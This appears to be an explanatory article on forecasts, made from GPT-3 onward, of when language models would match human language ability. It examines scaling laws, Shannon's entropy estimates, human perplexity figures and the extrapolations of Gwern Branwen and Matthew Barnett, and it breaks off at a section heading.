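# Forecasts of human-level language from GPT-3 onward, and how they turned out

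## What could GPT-3 do, and what does "human-level language" mean?

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. GPT-3 was the largest such model at the time, and it could translate, answer questions and write short news stories, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Some researchers and forecasters then expected language models to reach human-level language within about five to ten years, while others denied that larger models would get there at all. They often left "human-level language" undefined, and the phrase covers several different achievements.

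### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise that token's probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

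The score in this exercise is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the true next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. Each side of a fair coin has probability one half, so the surprise of every toss is 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, the surprise is only 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, and the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The general formula for this average, −Σ p log₂ p, is the entropy that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, as *The Mathematics of Communication* explains.

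Someone who doesn't know that the coin is bent, and assigns each side a probability of one half, has a loss of 1 bit per toss. Learning about the bend lowers the loss to 0.47 bits. The loss can't go any lower because the rest is due to real chance, and this remainder is called the irreducible loss. Even a perfect reader cannot know which of several good words a writer will choose, so text also has an irreducible loss, though nobody knows exactly how large it is.

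Some forecasts give the loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Others use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. It is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between. The fair coin has a perplexity of 2 and the bent coin one of 1.38. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. The previous record for a model without special training on that collection was 35.8, so the loss fell from about 5.2 to 4.4 bits per word.

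Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens. Bits per character avoids this problem by dividing the total loss in bits by the number of characters. English words average about four and a half letters plus a space, so a token of 0.7 words is roughly four characters, and a loss of 4 bits per token is about 1 bit per character. The measure also allows comparison with people. Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time and estimated from their guesses that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later narrowed that to 1.1 or less.

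### GPT-3 and its scores

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, most of them from filtered web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. It also trained seven smaller models of the same design on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

The paper became known for how Brown and colleagues tested these models. In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a trained model, which meant training it further on thousands of examples of one task. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 worked examples in its prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and then a new case to complete, without changing its parameters. This is called few-shot use (one-shot with a single example, zero-shot with only an instruction). In one demonstration, they defined an invented verb, to "farduddle",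 as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 produced a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

Three of the tests in the paper allow a comparison with people. In LAMBADA the task is to supply the last word of a passage from a novel. One passage describes a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water under a tree and ends "It almost made up for the lack of", where the missing word is coffee. A reader needs the whole passage, not just the last sentence, to work out the word. With examples in the prompt (the "few-shot" setting), GPT-3 got 86.4 percent right, and without them it got 76.2 percent. The previous record was 68 percent. The examples apparently helped by making clear that the answer should be exactly one word.

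OpenAI's *Better language models*, which announced GPT-2, lists human accuracy on LAMBADA as 95 percent or more. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the missing word from the full text and up to ten others failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one candidate in 25 met both conditions. This selection builds a near-perfect human score into the test, so the score is a poor measure of how well people guess words in ordinary prose. In more than 80 percent of the passages, readers also see the missing word somewhere before the gap.

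SuperGLUE is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models with each other and with people. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled it from eight English tasks that most college-educated speakers can do. They made it harder than its predecessor, GLUE, because models had passed the human score on GLUE in little more than a year. The human baseline on SuperGLUE is 89.8. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That was slightly above BERT-Large, an older model that researchers had fine-tuned for the tasks (69.0), and far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). GPT-3's results varied widely from task to task, according to figures from Brown and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

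| Task | Question | GPT-3, few-shot | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news story fills the gap? (exact match) | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, according to this passage? | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| WSC | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 69.0 | 93.6 |
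| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 49.4 | 80.0 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance, which is 50 percent, on WiC, and Brown and colleagues could not find a wording of the task that helped. They suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two sentences.

The human baseline also has weaknesses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that for several of the tasks, it comes from the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 test questions. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the average voter, so the baseline is not what a typical person would score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) already lists DeBERTa, a fine-tuned Microsoft model, at 90.3 on the benchmark, above the human baseline. GPT-3's scores are now six years old and only of historical interest.

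The news-article test measured whether people could tell machine text from human text. The researchers gave each model 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site and had it write an article of about 200 words per headline. For each model, around 80 Americans then judged which articles a machine had written. They were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with GPT-3, while guessing would give 50 percent. In a second experiment, with articles of around 500 words, readers were again right 52 percent of the time with GPT-3. To check that readers were paying attention, the researchers included a deliberately bad model, and readers were right 86 percent of the time with that one. But readers could not question the writer and had no particular reason to check facts, which were a weak point because GPT-3 had no knowledge of the events behind the headlines.

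### Why a smooth curve invited forecasts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its training data or its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L followed a simple rule in the number of parameters N:

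L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the choice of tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by 5 percent. Ten times the parameters cuts it by about 16 percent, and halving it takes roughly 9,000 times as many. For training compute, with data and model size chosen well, the exponent is smaller, at 0.050. Loss therefore falls slowly with scale, but it falls regularly. The rule is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend.

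Taken literally, the formula would bring the loss to zero, which would mean text with no uncertainty in it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of this in the range they tested. Later work usually adds a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C may be compute, data or size, and L∞ is the irreducible loss. Only the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks. The book treats such a law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one setting to another. The floor matters to forecasters because the two formulas give nearly the same predictions far above it but diverge close to it.

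GPT-3 was in effect a test of the rule. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, with model size growing as the 0.73 power of compute and data only as the 0.27 power. Ten times the compute therefore meant a model about 5.4 times larger trained on less than twice the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to models as large as GPT-3, though researchers revised it in 2022 in favour of more data. When OpenAI plotted the loss of its eight models, along with some much smaller ones, the points stayed close to the predicted line over a further 100-fold increase in compute.

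Many people had expected the curves to bend. The writer Gwern Branwen admitted in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* to having thought that they were starting to, and that going past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that size with no visible bend. Its average score across 42 benchmarks also rose with size, so the falling loss evidently came with better performance on tasks. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants at a workshop of researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere expected the trends to continue in much larger models. The pattern has held up well in later work. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the loss of Pythia, a family of small open models, falls from 1.49 to 0.82 bits per byte between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, again along a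 power law.

Still, the line isn't enough to put a date on human-level language. *Predictions for GPT-N*, an early attempt to extend GPT-3's benchmark results, warned that eight models spanning three orders of magnitude are thin support for a projection over many more. The line also predicts only the loss at a given size, so a forecaster must separately estimate what a model with that loss can do. GPT-3's smooth loss curve did not show at what size particular abilities would improve. On ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the seven smaller models scored at chance and only the largest began to do better. Arithmetic scores also jumped abruptly at the largest size.

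### Four yardsticks

A forecast also needs a finishing line. The forecasts made after GPT-3 used four, often without saying which.

The oldest meaning is predicting text as well as people do, which goes back to Shannon's guessing game. Mahoney regards this ability as equivalent to solving artificial intelligence. The idea is that good prediction can require almost anything a reader knows. Supplying "coffee" in the breakfast passage, for example, requires knowing what people drink in the morning. This definition is also by far the most convenient for forecasters, because the scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Given the human loss, a forecaster can use the scaling law to estimate how much compute a model would need to match it. But the human loss is hard to measure, because no person can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens.

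Human-level language can be defined as matching human scores on benchmarks, which anyone can check by repeating the test. But the answer depends on which people the model has to match. GPT-3 scored 65.2 percent on old analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where the average applicant got 57 percent. By that standard, it was above human level in 2020. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79.3 percent against 95.6 percent for people. Benchmarks can also miss important abilities. Gwern Branwen thought the standard tests gave hardly any hint of the jokes and poems GPT-3 could produce.

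The third yardstick, passing for a person in conversation, comes from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. This is a harder test than the news-article one, because the judge can follow up an odd answer and steer towards whatever the machine is likely to get wrong. But the result depends on the judge. In the 1960s, people credited the chatbot Eliza, a very simple program, with intelligence.

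Doing language work as well as a person means translating a contract, editing a report, answering a customer's letter or summarising a meeting so that whoever needed the work would accept it in place of a competent person's. This standard matters most economically and is the hardest to apply, because such work has no answer key and a single error may spoil it. Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, a summary of the same workshop, reports that GPT-3 could write convincing essays but also plausible-looking text that proved false on inspection, so an editor would have had to check all of it. Whether the model understood anything is a separate question from whether its work was acceptable, and one participant remarked that a man who spoke no French had recently won the French Scrabble championship.

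### Form and function

Fluent prose makes these yardsticks easy to confuse, and a distinction from cognitive science helps to separate them. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right. A formally competent English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and says "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" even though "cabinet", the noun nearest the verb, is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. The paper discusses four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and working out what other people think and intend.

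Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The brain areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some patients with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Because language and thinking can be separate in people, Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring that a model that is good at language is also good at thinking, or that one that is bad at thinking is also bad at language. Critics make the second mistake when they cite a model's reasoning errors as proof that it has not learned English.

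*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines the open question of whether language models have separate machinery for formal and functional competence, as the brain does. In performance, formal competence has tended to come first. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 and early 2024 were near human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. On BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, even a model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86 percent, compared with 89 percent for people. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same order of learning in small open models. OLMo 2 passes 80 percent on BLiMP within its first 25 billion tokens of training but needs at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief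 tasks, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge.

The four yardsticks test these two competences to different degrees. Predicting text rewards both. A 200-word news article can pass with formal competence and a little general knowledge. A long conversation with a suspicious judge, or a day of paid work, depends much more on functional competence.

A model can therefore be above human level on one measure and below it on another. The clearest case is *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), in which 60 people read random web text and guessed the next token at every step, making more than 18,000 guesses in all. They were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. People's unfamiliarity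 with tokens explains some of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, but people still did not catch up. Those who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2 did, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, and GPT-2 was larger than some of the models that beat people at guessing the next token. To predict well, a model has to assign the right probabilities to everything that might plausibly come next, including rare names and quirks of punctuation that no reader cares about, whereas writing well requires finding one good continuation after another and keeping the whole text coherent. Language models had overtaken people on next-token accuracy before GPT-3 existed, so anyone who in 2020 still placed human-level language five or ten years away must have been using a different measure, or a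 different estimate of how well people predict.

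## How was progress in predicting text turned into a date?

To estimate when models would predict text as well as people, a forecaster needed the loss of current models, the loss of people, and the speed at which the gap was closing. OpenAI's papers gave the loss of current models. Most forecasters took the human loss from an experiment that Claude Shannon published in 1951, and their dates depended heavily on which end of his range of estimates they chose.

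### Shannon's guessing game

The range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character comes from very little data. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and reduced them to 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space. A reader who knew the preceding letters guessed at the next one until she got it right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that Shannon's wife was the only reader.

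To turn guesses into bits, Shannon replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken. The text becomes a row of numbers, most of them 1. An identical twin of the reader, who would make exactly the same guesses, could turn the numbers back into the text, so the numbers carry all the information in it. If q₁ is the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on, the entropy of the text lies between two limits:

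Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The guesses give only upper and lower limits on the entropy because they show how the reader ranked the letters but not how sure the reader was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess the other 20 percent. If every letter had an 80–20 split between two candidates, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60 percent of the letters were certain and the rest were split evenly between two candidates, the guess counts would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. For the Jefferson passages with 100 letters of context, the two limits were 1.3 and 0.6 bits.

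The 0.6 figure is the lowest entropy compatible with the guess counts, not a score that anyone achieved. Shannon proved the formula only for a perfect guesser, though some rough calculations suggested it held for people too. Experiments that measured people's own predictions more directly gave results near the upper limit. Cover and King had people bet on the next letter, which reveals how confident they are, and found 1.25 to 1.35 bits, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009). Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game online with 683 people and sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Their lowest direct upper limit was 1.41 bits, with about 70 letters of context, and extending the trend to unlimited context gave 1.22.

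Before GPT-3, papers on language models usually reported perplexity per word, so forecasters had to convert between that and bits per character. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, an entropy of b bits per character gives a word perplexity of 2 to the power of 5.5b.

| Bits per character | Where the figure comes from | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Shannon's lower limit | 9.8 |
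| 0.648 | A version of the lower limit that later forecasters used | 11.8 |
| 1.22 | Ren and colleagues | 105 |
| 1.3 | Shannon's upper limit | 142 |

Because the bits are in the exponent, each extra 0.1 bit per character raises the word perplexity by 46 percent. A range that looks narrow in bits therefore runs from about 10 to about 140 in perplexity. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, well inside that range. If the lower limit is taken as the human level, GPT-3 was still some way short of it, and if the upper limit is, GPT-3 was long past it.

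### A human perplexity of 12

*Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017) popularized the figure of 12. It reached that figure by a different method, estimating how low a model's perplexity would have to be before people could no longer tell its sentences from real ones.

Shen and colleagues trained 24 language models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of sentences from English newspapers. The simplest models counted which word most often followed the previous two. The best were LSTMs, a type of neural network that was standard before the GPT models. The researchers picked 400 sentences, kept the first eight words of each, and had every model finish them by repeatedly adding its most probable next word. After the opening "Wednesday was the first day at school for", the newspaper had named a set of quadruplets.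 A simple counting model continued with "the first time in the first time in the", and an LSTM with something about the school's president.

On a crowdsourcing site, 288 native English speakers rated the real and machine-made endings on a four-step scale from clearly human to clearly unhuman. The score for each model, and for the real sentences, was the number rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly unhuman. Real sentences scored 7.95, while the best LSTM, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51.

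Shen and colleagues plotted the scores against the logarithm of perplexity, fitted a cubic curve and extended it until it reached the score of real sentences, at a perplexity of 12. They concluded that language models needed "about 10 to 20 more years of research", which from 2017 means 2027 to 2037. They gave no calculation for those years, although their graphs mark when each kind of model first came into use.

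The curve fits the 24 models closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.953, but this is weak support for extending it to human level. Sixteen of the models had perplexities above 65, and all of those scored 0.71 or less, so most of the points lie on a flat stretch where almost any curve would fit. The scores of the few good models are scattered. One with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, while another with a higher perplexity of 45.7 scored 2.08. The supposed human level is 1.5 bits per word beyond the best model, almost half the distance between the worst model and the best. There are no data over that stretch, and there is no reason to think that human judgements follow a cubic.

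Other measures also made the gap look quite different. Shen and colleagues repeated the exercise with the share of words in a text that a model had ranked as most likely. By that fit, a human-level model would need to score 40.5 percent, and the best LSTM already scored 36.2 percent.

The 12 is an estimate for a hypothetical model whose half-sentences would pass as newspaper text as often as real ones do. It is not any person's perplexity, since nobody in the experiment predicted anything. Shen and colleagues considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient for a perfect language model, and they called the experiment preliminary. Judges marked quite a few real sentences as clearly unhuman because of technical terms or the way the software had split up the text.

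They did find reassurance in Shannon's lower limit, which they gave as 0.648 bits per character. At 5.5 characters per word, that is a perplexity of 11.8, almost exactly their own result. But Shannon's paper gives the limit as 0.6, a perplexity of 9.8, and its full range goes up to 142, so an estimate of 50 or 100 would also have agreed with it.

### One slide, two datasets

In a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro compared the perplexities of GPT-2 (35.8), GPT-3 (20.5) and humans (12). On these numbers, GPT-3 had closed about half the gap between GPT-2 and humans, measured in bits per word, in little more than a year. The comparison then circulated in online discussions of how close GPT-3 was to human level.

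The figures on the slide come from different tests. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores are for the Penn Treebank, while the human figure of 12 is Shen and colleagues' estimate for the One Billion Word Benchmark. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, since some texts are harder to predict. GPT-2 scored about 42 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, but Brown and colleagues did not report a score there for GPT-3 because too much of the benchmark was in GPT-3's training data. Nobody has a human figure for the Penn Treebank, so the slide's comparison can't be made on either test.

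GPT-2's perplexity of 42 also counts against Shen and colleagues' curve, which produced the figure of 12. The best LSTM from 2017 had a better perplexity, 33.6, so the curve implies that GPT-2 should have written less convincingly than the LSTM, but its writing was plainly more convincing. The LSTM, unlike GPT-2, had trained on the same newspapers that the test was drawn from. The benchmark also shuffles its sentences, so models can't use the preceding text as context. When models have trained on different text, their perplexities on one collection are a poor guide to how human their writing looks.

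### Gwern Branwen's compute calculation

Shen and colleagues had extended a trend in research. Gwern Branwen instead used the scaling law for training compute, in a calculation that appears as a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI's fit for GPT-3 and its smaller relatives was

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where L is the loss in nats per token and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.73. Gwern Branwen guessed that people have about half that loss, 0.86, and asked how many times GPT-3's compute, x, a model would need to match them:

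2.57 × (3640x)^−0.048 = 0.86

Dividing 2.57 by 0.86 gives 2.99, so 3640x must equal 2.99 to the power of 20.8 (1/0.048). That is about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, which makes x about 2.2 million. The number is large because the exponent in the scaling law, 0.048, is small. Halving the loss takes 20.8 doublings of compute from any starting point. (Reaching exactly half of GPT-3's loss would take 1.9 million times its compute. The figure here is higher because the target was rounded down to 0.86.) Even a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.24, only 28 percent lower than GPT-3's.

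For a date, the calculation needs a rate of growth. Gwern Branwen tried two.

The faster projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had found for the years up to 2018. Gwern Branwen counted 22 doublings, which he calculated would take 6.3 years, until 2027. But a 2.2-million-fold increase takes only about 21 doublings, or 71 to 72 months. Counting from GPT-3's release in May 2020, that ends in the spring of 2026. This error matters less than the assumed growth rate, which multiplies compute by more than 11 every year. Branwen remarked that most people expected the trend to break down soon and that the prediction was a good illustration of why. Compute has grown more slowly since 2020.

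The other date is based on training cost. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, a model with 2.2 million times the compute would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. Gwern Branwen assumed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months and calculated when it would fall to $1 billion. That 10,000-fold reduction requires 13.3 halvings, which take just under 18 years and lead to 2038. The essay refers to 14 halvings, but these would take nearly 19 years and reduce the cost to about $600 million.

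The 16-month halving time came from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and covers only better algorithms for image recognition. Gwern Branwen read it as covering better hardware too. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They noted that hardware gains come on top of this, and would have been 11-fold over the same period at the traditional rate of Moore's law. Together, the two gains halve the cost about every nine and a half months. At that rate, the $1 billion model arrives around the end of 2030, some seven years sooner than Gwern Branwen's figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that progress was faster for language models, with the compute needed for a given perplexity halving about every eight months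 between 2012 and 2023, though the margin is wide, at 2 to 22 months.

Gwern Branwen introduced this extrapolation as irresponsible, but the result soon appeared elsewhere without that warning. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 2.2 million gives about 7 × 10²⁹ operations. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), an essay on what researchers could do with a trillion times more compute, Daniel Kokotajlo rounded this to 10³⁰ and cited it as the compute a brain-sized model would need to match people at predicting the next word.

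### Did people have half of GPT-3's loss?

The human loss is the weakest number in the calculation. Gwern Branwen had looked for a benchmark that listed perplexities for people, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found only LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, and GPT-3 had 3.0 without examples in the prompt and 1.92 with them. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 had given human perplexity as between 1 and 2, without citing a source.

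That range is too wide to use. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of 1 bit, and GPT-3 with examples was already slightly better, at 0.94 bits. A perplexity of 1 is a loss of zero, which no model will reach. At a perplexity of 1.39, people have half the loss of GPT-3 with examples. Gwern Branwen's estimate was thus a reasonable middle value in a range whose ends imply that models had already matched people or never would.

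The next step carried this ratio over from LAMBADA to ordinary web text. Lukas Finnveden, whom Kokotajlo quotes in a footnote, found the extrapolation odd for this reason. It takes the human gap from LAMBADA but the rate of improvement from general text prediction, although models were improving much faster on LAMBADA. The published figures bear this out. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the loss on LAMBADA fell by half, from 3.1 to 1.6 bits. GPT-2's perplexity on web text was about 10, or 2.3 nats, and GPT-3's loss on its own test text was 1.73, about a quarter lower. (*The Scaling Hypothesis* has this loss falling by half as well, but only because it compares GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats.)

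Finnveden thought that if progress on tests like LAMBADA continued as before, about 10²⁷ operations might be enough to bring errors down to the level of paid online workers. That is about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, rather than 2.2 million times, and compute that doubled every 3.4 months would get there in the autumn of 2023. The figure of 10³⁰ would apply only if progress on LAMBADA slowed to the rate for general text. Finnveden also objected that Gwern Branwen had ignored a limit in the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had expected the trend for compute to break down at some point beyond GPT-3, when models would run short of new text to learn from.

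A commenter on the forum LessWrong took a more direct approach and converted GPT-3's loss into Shannon's units. A loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits per token, or 0.62 bits per character at about four characters per token. That is almost at Shannon's lower limit and far below any result from experiments with people. By this conversion, GPT-3 had probably passed people at predicting text before anyone published a forecast about it, which fits the results of the later guessing test by Shlegeris and colleagues.

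The same conversion exposes a problem with the target of 0.86 nats. It works out at 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower limit. The main text of *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts people at 0.7 bits per character, so the essay contains two human levels that differ by more than a factor of two. With an exponent as small as 0.048, this makes an enormous difference. Putting several human levels into Gwern Branwen's formula, at four characters per token, gives the following:

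| Assumed human level, bits per character | Loss, nats per token | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Date if compute doubles every 3.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.94 | 0.1 times | before GPT-3 |
| 0.6 | 1.66 | 2.4 times | autumn 2020 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 106 times | spring 2022 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 11,000 times | spring 2024 |
| 0.31 | 0.86 | 2.2 million times | spring 2026 |

The losses in the later rows may be unreachable. The formula sets no lower limit on loss, but if the irreducible loss of web text is higher than 0.86 nats, no amount of compute will bring a model down to that figure.

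The conversion also has weaknesses. GPT-3's test text contained capitals, punctuation and numbers, while Shannon's had only 27 symbols. The number of characters per token also varies with the model and the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports between four and five characters per token for recent models. At five, GPT-3's loss would be 0.5 bits per character.

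Context is a bigger difference. Shannon's reader saw at most 100 letters, whereas GPT-3 could use 2,048 tokens, or around 8,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues measured how much context helps by running four small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss was within Shannon's range. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested, with no sign of levelling off. Some of GPT-3's apparent lead over people therefore comes from having more context. A fair comparison would give a person the same 8,000 characters.

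### Barnett's straight lines

In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), an essay for the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus, Matthew Barnett plotted record scores by date, without considering compute. He then extended the trend until it met Shannon's estimate.

The scores came from Papers With Code, a website where researchers entered their results. Barnett used every text-prediction benchmark with at least five record-setting papers, including at least one from 2020 or later. He converted the scores to entropy and fitted a straight line to each benchmark in two ways. The first used one point for each new record. The second used the current record every 14 days, so longer-lasting records counted for more. The forecast was the date on which the line reached 0.6 bits per character.

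With one point per record, the median date across the benchmarks was 18 June 2022 and the mean was 23 December 2024. Some benchmarks gave dates less than a year away. The character-level version of the Penn Treebank gave 2034, far later than any other, which helped make the mean two and a half years later than the median. Barnett concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty.

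Barnett defined a "human-level" model as one whose loss equals the entropy of the text, which would make it a perfect predictor. Barnett conceded that such a model would strictly be superhuman. Barnett set aside Shannon's upper limit, which GPT-3 had easily beaten, because people can understand English well without being good at guessing letters. This is a fair point, but it means the target is not based on how well people predict text.

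Barnett tested thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 bits per character and reported that they moved the date by a few years at most. On the Penn Treebank, where words average 5.6 characters, a threshold of 0.8 bits is a perplexity of 22, which GPT-3 had already beaten. A threshold of 0.6 is a perplexity of 10, and 0.4 is about 5. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the record for models not specially trained on the Treebank fell from 0.92 to 0.78 bits per character. A straight line through those two points reaches 0.6 at the end of 2021 and 0.4 in the second half of 2023, so each 0.1 bit moves the date by about ten months. Barnett's median date was less than a year away, so a shift that would be small in a forecast reaching decades ahead could move it into the past or multiply the wait several times over.

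The choice of benchmark mattered even more. The word-level and character-level versions of the Penn Treebank contain the same newspaper articles, so their entropy per character ought to be about the same, but only the character-level version gave a date of 2034. The difference must come largely from who entered results for each version and what their models had trained on. Barnett noted that entries on Papers With Code were unreliable and incomplete, and that many recent records came from models with extra training data, which could be considered cheating.

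It is also doubtful that one threshold suits every benchmark, as Barnett acknowledged. Shannon's figure of 0.6 comes from readers predicting the text of a biography, and he remarked that readers generally did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems were also much harder for models to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and that for poems the loss did seem to level off as the context grew. If newspapers have a higher entropy than the biography, a line extrapolated from newspaper scores will still reach 0.6, but real models' scores will stay above it.

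A straight-line forecast lowers the loss by the same amount each year and eventually takes it below zero, which is impossible. Under a scaling law, steady exponential growth in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage each year, so the yearly gains shrink. With Gwern Branwen's formula and compute doubling every 3.4 months, the loss falls by 11 percent a year. The drop is 0.19 nats in the first year after GPT-3 but only 0.11 in the sixth. A straight line at the first year's pace would go from 1.73 to 0.86 nats in four and a half years instead of six. The difference would be larger if the loss could not fall below some level above zero.

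Barnett's essay opens with a warning that the model is only a linear regression, does not represent Barnett's considered view and may contain mistakes. Barnett defended the model by arguing that it is easier to say a trend will slow down than to propose a better model, and that a more careful analysis was unlikely to move the date by more than 20 years.

Later records allow a partial check of Barnett's forecast. In February 2021, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the record perplexity two years later on WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. They expected 15.5, and the actual record was 14.8. At 5.5 characters per word, that is about 0.7 bits per character, so the record had still not reached Barnett's threshold eight months after the median date. But the question excluded models with extra training data, which Barnett's records had included. A closer test was Metaculus'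 *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021), which covered the word-level Penn Treebank at the end of 2024. The median forecast was 19.9, only slightly better than GPT-3's 20.5 and well above 10. Metaculus annulled the question without a result.

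## Is matching people at predicting text the right target?

The forecasts that relied on loss all used indirect evidence for the human level. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and Euan McLean tried to measure it directly, and their results imply that models had already passed it. Matthew Barnett, whose trend lines were based on loss, then developed a different test with a colleague.

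### Measuring people directly

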